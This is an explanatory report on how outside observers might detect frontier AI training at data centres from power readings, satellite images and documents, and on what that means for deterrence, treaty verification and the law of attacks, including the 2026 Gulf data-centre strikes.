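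The training part of the simulation comes from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, who built it to study the stability of the grid. Each simulated run has a basic rate *f* between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second. Computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of a step, and power then falls by about 30 percent while the chips exchange results. Step number *i* lasts

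*T*ᵢ = 1 ÷ (*f* × (1 + *ξ*ᵢ))

seconds, where *ξ*ᵢ is a random number, usually between −0.1 and 0.1, drawn afresh for each step. These random differences make the line wider, but they don't move its center, because long and short steps average out.

Real runs also have persistent delays, which do move the line. A single overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. If a run takes one step a second and a fault cuts its speed by 20 percent, each step takes 1.25 seconds and the line moves from 1.0 to 0.8 cycles per second. The researchers added these frequency shifts to Ko and Zhu's model.

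A simple test that looks for a sharp peak in the spectrum of the whole recording works poorly when the line's frequency wanders. In the simulations, one such test detected 98 percent of runs when the frequency stayed constant, 59 percent when it typically strayed by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23 percent when it typically strayed by 0.4.

### How the tracker follows the line

The researchers instead used a method called Viterbi tracking, which sonar engineers and gravitational-wave physicists had already used to follow drifting tones. It works like this:

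1. The program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames. Each lasts 16 seconds and starts 8 seconds after the one before.
2. In every frame, it measures the strength of the variation at 23 frequencies, spaced 0.0625 apart between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It compares each strength with the median strength in the same frame.
4. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each and paying a penalty for every change of frequency.

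The comparison in the third step gives each frequency a contrast

*L* = ln(*S* ÷ *S*ₘ)

where *S* is its strength and *S*ₘ is the median. A frequency of median strength has a contrast of 0, and one ten times as strong has a contrast of about 2.3. Because the program compares each frame only with itself, a general rise in the site's power doesn't look like a line.

The recording's score is the average contrast along the best path, minus the average penalty:

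*V* = max[(*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ) − *λ*(*d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)] ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of frames, *L*ⱼ is the contrast of the path's frequency in frame *j*, and *d*ⱼ is the number of 0.0625-cycle steps the path moved from the previous frame. The penalty *λ* is 1 per step, and "max" means the program uses the path with the largest result.

With a penalty for changing frequency, the tracker can follow a slowly moving line without jumping to random spikes. If the line moves up one step, so that the contrast is 2.3 at the new frequency and 0.3 at the old one, following it scores 1.3 after the penalty of 1, compared with 0.3 for staying. If a random spike of 2.3 instead appears two steps away for a single frame, visiting it would add 2.0 to the path's score but incur penalties of 4 for going there and back, so the path stays where it is.

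The program doesn't have to check all 23³⁶ (about 10⁴⁹) possible paths. For each frequency in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, because a worse path to the same point can't become the better one later. This takes about 18,500 comparisons for the whole recording.

Every recording has a best path, even if it only connects random peaks. The researchers therefore scored simulated recordings in which inference had replaced the main training run and chose a threshold of about 0.91, which 1 percent of them exceeded. Their example inference recording scored 0.73.

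### How well it worked in simulation

The simulated facility devotes 90 percent of its AI power to one large job, which is either training or inference. Four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the tracker detected every large training run in five-minute recordings when the line typically strayed by up to 0.4 cycles per second. It detected 99 percent of them when the drift was 0.8 and 96 percent when it was 1.5. An honest operator would probably have less drift than 1.5.

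The researchers also calculated how well a nearly ideal test would do if given the exact average spectra of training and inference in their model. It detected every run, so the tracker used nearly all of the available evidence. But they used only 200 recordings of each kind, so the 1 percent false-alarm rate is based on just two recordings.

Even at exactly 1 percent, a site without a large training run would cause about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute windows. The researchers reduce this by combining the windows. For each one, they calculate *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large run that score at least as high. They then multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by

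*e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

and raise an alarm when the total passes 1,000. An ordinary window with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.7, so quiet periods lower it. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, so two of them in a row at the start are enough for an alarm after ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule raised three false alarms.

### What the meter has to record

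The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33 percent with one reading a second, and to 32 percent when the meter averaged each reading over a full second, even at 20 readings a second.

Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out fast variation. A swing that repeats 1.3 times a second then appears in the readings as one that repeats 0.7 times a second, which the tracker can still find. A meter with a sharp filter would remove the swing, so it would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the tracker's full range.

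Averaging weakens a swing because each reading combines high and low power. If the swing repeats *f* times a second and each reading averages over *τ* seconds, the share that remains is

|sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*)|

The sine can't exceed 1, so the share can't exceed 1 ÷ (π*fτ*), which shrinks as the averaging time grows. For a 30-megawatt swing that repeats 0.9 times a second, this gives:

| Averaging time | Share of the swing left | Size of the remaining swing |
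|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 99 percent | 30 MW |
| 0.5 seconds | 70 percent | 21 MW |
| 1 second | 11 percent | 3.3 MW |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.04 percent | At most 12 kW |
| 1 hour | At most 0.01 percent | At most 3 kW |

Even a perfectly accurate 15-minute meter could not recover the line from the last 12 kilowatts. Readings can only show cycles at least twice as long as the gap between them, which means half an hour or more for 15-minute data and two hours or more for hourly data. Any trace of a one-second cycle would appear as a slight irregularity between readings, far smaller than the changes caused by weather and ordinary use. The utility data that investigators could most easily obtain therefore can't reveal a training run in this way.

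### How far to trust the simulation

Nobody has tried the tracker on power measurements from a real AI facility. Ko and Zhu took their training figures from published measurements but said data from the newest kind of data center were not public. The tracker's developers planned to test it on real training across many GPUs but did not yet have the equipment.

The inference part of the simulation is less certain. Ko and Zhu left inference out because they expected it to be small, intermittent and on separate low-power equipment, which doesn't fit a site like Colossus 1. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* therefore uses a new model of inference, based on how serving software schedules its work but not checked against measurements. The researchers deliberately made its fluctuations large so that training would be harder to pick out. But if real inference has a regular rhythm that the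 model lacks, the threshold would be too low, and ordinary inference would push the false alarm rate above the intended 1 percent.

The tracker also searches only for synchronous training at 0.3 to 1.7 steps per second. It could miss a run whose steps take four seconds, unless the verifier extended the search to lower frequencies and used longer frames. Power in Choukse and colleagues' real training job swung at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second, a wider range than the tracker covers.

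All three studies also consider operators who try to conceal training. They find that concealment can make training harder to detect, but it usually slows training or makes the model learn less efficiently.

### Other loads that look like training

The tracker finds a steady, slowly changing rhythm, whatever produces it. To see how serious this problem is, the researchers simulated five loads that train nothing:

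- full training steps whose results the software throws away
- the calculation of gradients without any change to the model
- a repeating calculation unrelated to AI
- a power controller that switches between two levels
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

They tested three more elaborate classifiers, two of which used the tracker's score among other features. All three had perfectly separated training from ordinary simulated inference, but each labelled at least 97 percent of the recordings of each of these five loads as training.

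If two loads produce the same power record, no analysis of that record can tell them apart. An operator doing only permitted work could therefore be accused of training. This could happen with a service that processes prompts in bulk, because it repeats similar calculations and data transfers. Hardware can also cause a rhythm in the power record. The researchers measured one of about 0.3 to 0.45 cycles per second on an A100, which came from the card's own power management. It would probably matter less in a large cluster, because the cards' rhythms would not be synchronized.

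Gravitational-wave physicists deal with a similar problem by keeping a list of frequencies that their own instruments produce. A verifier could make such a list for each data center, but would first need access to study its equipment.

### Small training jobs that the rules allow

A regulator might permit fine-tuning or small training runs and forbid only large ones. The permitted jobs would also produce lines, and the height of a line doesn't show how large the job is. A swing of 3 megawatts could come from 10,000 chips that each drop by 300 watts or from 30,000 that each drop by 100 watts.

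The site's total power use doesn't settle the question either. Kimpson and colleagues describe the power a machine draws as

*P* = *rF* + *P*₀

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation takes, and *P*₀ is the power used for everything else. A meter measures only *P*. The energy per operation depends on things like the chip's voltage and the precision of the numbers, so the same power can mean many cheap operations or fewer expensive ones.

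Researchers used measurements on A100s to calculate how much undeclared computing a power record might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116 percent of the machine's maximum computing rate in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because undeclared work could use less precise numbers, which chips process faster. It fell to about 6 percent under a set of restrictions that included letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the same conditions. Power readings alone are therefore a poor way to enforce a limit on the size of training runs.

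### Smoothing between the chips and the meter

In most of the simulations, the chips' power swings reach the meter unchanged. Many large sites now smooth their load for the sake of the grid, which could unintentionally hide the line. The researchers tested partial smoothing by weakening the swings in a band around a chosen frequency. Removing half of the swing made almost no difference, but removing 90 to 100 percent of it near one cycle per second reduced detection to between 45 and 63 percent. They did not simulate equipment that flattens the load completely, although Meta reports that its software removed the training pulses at a real site.

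A utility could install a fast enough meter at the grid connection without entering the site, but a large battery on the site would smooth the load before it reached the meter. A verifier with access to the site could move the meter closer to the chips or measure the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

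## How confident a judgement from outside can be

An observer with a fast power meter close to the chips may be able to recognize training, but most observers will never get to install one. They have to judge a site from several weaker signs, some of which give largely the same information. An investor can tolerate the remaining doubt more easily than a government that is considering an attack.

### The signs compared

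The table lists the main signs from the site cases and the power studies, with examples of where each one helped or misled.

| Sign | What it helps to establish | Where it worked | Where it failed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor cooling | That a building is a data center, that it holds accelerators, and how many | Horinger, where it separated dense halls from lighter ones | New Carlisle, which has little of it to see | Satellite images |
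| Backup generators | That a building is a data center, and its power | New Carlisle, where permits probably supplied the power estimate | Fairwater Wisconsin, where the estimate would be about 70 percent too low | Images and permits |
| Moving fans, vapor, heat | That a hall is running | Horinger and Red Oak | At every site, as evidence of what the computers are doing | Satellite or drone images |
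| Layout and power density | Accelerators and, weakly, training | Fairwater, where the density fits racks of accelerators | Microsoft's British site, which has similar clusters for serving users | Images and floor areas |
| Fiber between campuses | Training across several sites | Fairwater, where Microsoft described its network | Colossus, where linking campuses reportedly caused delays | Company statements, some permits |
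| Name of the tenant | Whose run it might be | New Carlisle | Colossus 1, which changed tenants with no visible sign | Contracts, filings, press reports |
| Owner's statement about use | Training, and sometimes which run | Colossus 2, where a prospectus named Grok 5 | New Carlisle, where "training and inference" fits any split | Public documents |
| Power readings every 15 minutes | How busy a site is, and when | Could show a daily cycle or a sudden stop | Too slow for the rhythm of training steps | The utility's records |
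| Several power readings a second | Training | Simulations, with at least 96 percent of large runs detected | Simulated loads that imitate training, and heavy smoothing | A meter on the site's supply |
| Readings at the chip | Training | Tests on one to eight GPUs, with 97 to 98 percent accuracy | A different test setup, where one classifier took all prompt reading for training | Software or probes inside the hall |

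An observer without access to the site or its power supply gets direct evidence of training only from the owner's statements, which the owner can withhold or distort. Measurements are harder to fake, but an observer can't use them to identify the decisive training run.

The table probably makes the methods that use images and documents look better than they are. Its sites are large, recent and well publicized, and no operator seems to have tried hard to hide one.

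### A worked example with invented numbers

Analysts can combine signs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds of a claim by a ratio, which compares how often the evidence turns up when the claim is true with how often it turns up when the claim is false:

odds after = odds before × (frequency at host sites ÷ frequency at other sites)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country has 20 large AI sites, and its leading developer has spread its decisive training run over two of them. A site picked at random has a 10 percent chance of hosting part of the run, or odds of 1 to 9. The observer then finds a sign at the site that 90 percent of host sites and 30 percent of other sites have, which gives a ratio of 3. A second sign, found at 80 percent of host sites and 40 percent of other sites, gives a ratio of 2. There may also be a reliable statement that is 20 times as likely if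 the site hosts part of the run as if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Chance that the site hosts the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10 percent |
| First sign | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25 percent |
| Both signs, if independent | 3 × 2 | 6 to 9 | 40 percent |
| The statement alone | 20 | 20 to 9 | 69 percent |
| Both signs and the statement, if all are independent | 3 × 2 × 20 | 120 to 9 | 93 percent |

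The second sign counts in full only if it is independent of the first, meaning that sites with the first sign are no more likely to have the second, both among host sites and among sites without the run. Suppose instead that, among sites with the first sign, 85 percent of host sites and 80 percent of the others also have the second. The ratio for the second sign is then only 85 ÷ 80, or about 1.06, and seeing it raises the chance that the site hosts the run from 25 percent to 26.

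The statement raises the chance more than both signs together, but a ratio of 20 is hard to reach. It would hold if, for example, the owner made such a statement 40 percent of the time when it was true and only 2 percent of the time when it was false. Silence would then lower the chance from 10 percent to about 6 percent. A vaguer claim that the site "trains and serves" models might be only twice as likely at a host site, which would raise the chance from 10 percent to 18 percent. Five newspapers quoting the same executive count as one statement.

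The ratio can also change once a rival starts acting on such statements. An owner who expects an attack has a reason to keep quiet about the real site and perhaps to talk up another one.

The same arithmetic limits what a power meter can contribute. Suppose 6 of the 18 other sites are busy with large training runs of less importance, and the remaining 12 aren't training anything large. A test that detects 96 percent of large runs, with false alarms at 1 percent of the other sites, would on average flag

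2 × 0.96 + 6 × 0.96 + 12 × 0.01 = 7.8 sites

of which 1.92, or 25 percent, would be hosting the decisive run. A perfect test would flag all eight training sites and leave the observer with the same 25 percent.

### Why size, cooling and power density are not separate signs

A large site, heavy cooling and high power density all have the same cause, a large number of tightly packed accelerators, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Once observers know that a hall holds many accelerators, they would more or less expect all three, whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

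The measurements also depend on one another. In Epoch AI's method, analysts often calculate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and dividing that power by the floor area gives the density. An error in the cooling estimate, like the one at Fairwater Wisconsin, therefore affects the cooling, power and density figures together. Comparing related measurements can still expose such an error, as it did there.

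Counting the three signs separately can badly distort a judgement. If an analyst gives each one a ratio of 2 and multiplies them, the chance in the example rises from 10 percent to 47 percent. If the three are really one sign with a ratio of 2, it should rise only to 18 percent. Even that may be too high, because the example began with 20 large AI sites. The observer had already used size to choose these candidates and shouldn't use it again to pick among them.

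Signs with different causes add more. A lease agreement and a power reading could both be wrong, but probably not for the same reason.

### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

Strategists disagree about whether governments could watch each other's AI projects well enough to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state that control, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

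The deterrence argument depends on rivals noticing a bid for dominance in time. Hendrycks and colleagues say a project to monopolize superintelligence would be "easily observed by satellite". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that a state can't easily put them underground. They also consider security at most AI companies too lax to keep information from well-resourced spies. Governments do have sources that public researchers lack, so they can learn more than satellite images and permits show.

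Jason Ross Arnold disputes this in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials and needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors used. He adds that a breakthrough may come too fast for spies to report it, that work may be spread across many laboratories and sites, and that spying itself could raise tensions.

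Arnold is concerned about errors in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. That mistake could lead to sabotage and then retaliation. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond. In the first case, the observer counts the chips correctly but misjudges their use, and satellite images give the least support for that judgement.

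Other critics have similar doubts. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the proposal's red lines are "unclear and unmonitorable". An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute questions whether great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognizable, for instance with distinct hardware. In the same collection, Karl Mueller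 points out that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's progress, so a false impression can be as dangerous as a real breakthrough. He also lists concealment and deception among the ways to protect AI facilities from attack, and both would make the facilities harder to identify from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to discuss their red lines, increase pressure in steps, and eventually supplement espionage with location checks and data center inspections. They answer the objection about speed by saying that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

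This is a fair defense of the proposal against doing nothing, but it involves conceding that visibility is poor. It also leaves a problem with the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues favor, the point at which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Much of that work would be inference and small experiments, so satellite images would show an ordinary AI campus, and a power meter tuned to detect one big synchronous run might register nothing unusual. Deterrence would then depend mainly on spies in the company or hackers in its computers. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the risk of disabling data centers that only serve consumers, and want states to find ways to tell these apart from data centers used for AI development.

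### What verification proposals leave to satellites

People who design AI treaties give satellites a small part. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what a state has declared and checking that it has left nothing out. They describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors such as power meters
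- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They class satellite images and open-source information as "less robust" supplements to these layers.

Independent layers help here for the same reason as in the worked example. If two independent layers would each miss a violation 20 percent of the time (another invented figure), both would miss it only 4 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues expect states could start the programs based on people soonest, although it's unclear how well those programs would work against loyal staff. States could probably get around the technical layers until engineers had developed them much further. Intelligence work may not need the other side's consent, but third parties can hardly check its findings.

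Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips, while many scattered sites may be able to train one model together. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart consider it "likely difficult" to classify a chip's work from its power use when the opponent is a state. Temporary access to the code would help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples. The detection studies of 2026 don't refute their 2024 assessment, since those methods also did poorly against some imitations of training.

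For sites that could host a forbidden run, they suggest a kind of bookkeeping. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check it, for instance by rerunning some of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too little unverified time is left to hide a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors verify 95 percent of their time over 90 days. That leaves

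100,000 × 24 × 90 × 0.05 = 10.8 million chip-hours

At 30 percent of peak speed, this unverified time is enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or less than 5 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. But 22 such sites would together have enough for a training run of that size, if they could work together. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unverified time across the whole country. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might need to monitor even sites with a few thousand chips.

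Images would still help inspectors decide where to go, and might reveal a large site that a state hadn't declared. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

### How sure is sure enough

The confidence an observer needs depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that acting on a correct judgement brings a gain *G*, and acting on a mistaken one brings a loss *L*. If *p* is the chance that the judgement is correct, acting pays on average when

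*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

An investor who stands to gain or lose the same amount needs to be only a little more than 50 percent confident to act. If a pointless inspection does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, about 9 percent is enough, so the starting chance of 10 percent in the worked example would justify asking to inspect all 20 sites. If a mistaken attack does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the attacker needs to be more than 95 percent confident, and all the evidence in the example combined does not reach that level. These ratios are also invented, and a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could do far more harm than they assume.

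An investor forecasting demand for electricity or chips may only need to estimate a site's power within a factor of 1.4. An attacker's gain can shrink even if the judgement is right. If the developer can resume half of its run at another site, the gain halves, and the confidence the attacker needs in the example rises from 95 percent to over 97 percent.

A percentage doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, US intelligence analysts have to distinguish the likelihood of a judgement from their confidence in its basis. The directive assigns words to ranges of probability, so the 10 percent in the example would be "very unlikely" (5 to 20 percent), 25 and 40 percent both "unlikely" (20 to 45), 69 percent "likely" (55 to 80) and 93 percent "very likely" (80 to 95).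 Analysts state their confidence separately and can't put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. They also have to distinguish information from assumptions and explain where the uncertainty comes from.

Following this standard, an analyst could write that a site very likely hosts part of the decisive run, then add in a separate sentence, "We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends heavily on one statement by the owner." Low confidence would be appropriate for almost any public judgement of this kind, because nobody outside the companies has a list of the sites where decisive runs took place. Outsiders therefore can't count how often each sign appeared at those sites and elsewhere, so the ratios for real sites are guesses.

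Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan a wartime attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but customary law still requires them to take precautions, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*.

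The law of armed conflict sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be that a target is military. How much doubt it allows depends on factors such as the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified it. On the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that the object is civilian.

Proving that a site hosts a decisive training run wouldn't settle whether it is a lawful target either. A military objective has to make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it has to offer a definite military advantage. According to Just Security, a data center must support military work now or be intended to do so, and having trained a model that an army later used isn't enough. A data center with both civilian and military users can qualify, as UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* also notes. The International Committee of the Red Cross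 says an attacker must still weigh the harm to the civilian parts of the building, while the United States and Israel treat the whole building as military. On the Red Cross view, an attacker therefore needs to know about the other tenants as well as the main one.

These rules cover the conduct of a war, but a peacetime strike to stop a rival's AI project would also have to be a lawful use of force. Mueller notes that striking first against an imminent attack may be legal, but that a preventive war usually isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. If so, the legal case for a strike would depend even more on the observer's judgement of what the rival is doing.

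### Claims about tenants in the Gulf strikes

Iran's attacks on commercial data centers in 2026 show how little public evidence there can be about who uses a site. In early March, drones directly struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Amazon's account in Fortune (2026). Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that an attacker has to determine whether a target is military before attacking it.

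Iran also made the more specific claim that the US military had used the data centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026). Just Security found no public information that any military involved in the war used these particular sites, and The Intercept (2026) also called their use unclear. Iran may have had secret intelligence, but its stated wish to "identify" the sites' role suggests that it wasn't sure.

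The little evidence available points both ways. The US military generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorizes an exception. But armies that use AI in fast-moving operations prefer to have computers nearby, so Just Security thinks any military use was more likely to involve running AI than storing data. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concludes that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes.

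Military contracts don't show which of Amazon's buildings do military work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* lists Amazon's and Google's long-term contracts with the Israeli military, and a $9 billion US military cloud contract that Amazon and Google share with Microsoft and Oracle. These contracts show that Amazon has military customers, but they are the same whichever building an observer is looking at, so in the terms of the worked example, their ratio for choosing among Amazon's sites is 1.

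The claims about Iranian sites are no better documented. US and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites civil society reports that one of them had links to the Revolutionary Guard. "Links" could mean that the Guard owned the data center, rented much of it or rented a few servers there. Opinio Juris says too little information is available to judge whether these strikes were lawful.

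Iran's later threats were mostly aimed at companies. On March 31 the Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 American technology and AI firms that it accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. It then claimed to have hit an Oracle site in Dubai and an Amazon site in Bahrain, though nobody had independently confirmed either strike. In July it claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), it said this was retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. That reason had nothing to do with who used the building.

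These accounts include no claim that a frontier training run was under way at a site. Iran did single out Stargate UAE, an AI campus intended partly for OpenAI, as a target. To justify an attack there by what the chips were doing, Iran would have needed much better evidence than either side has published about the buildings already hit.
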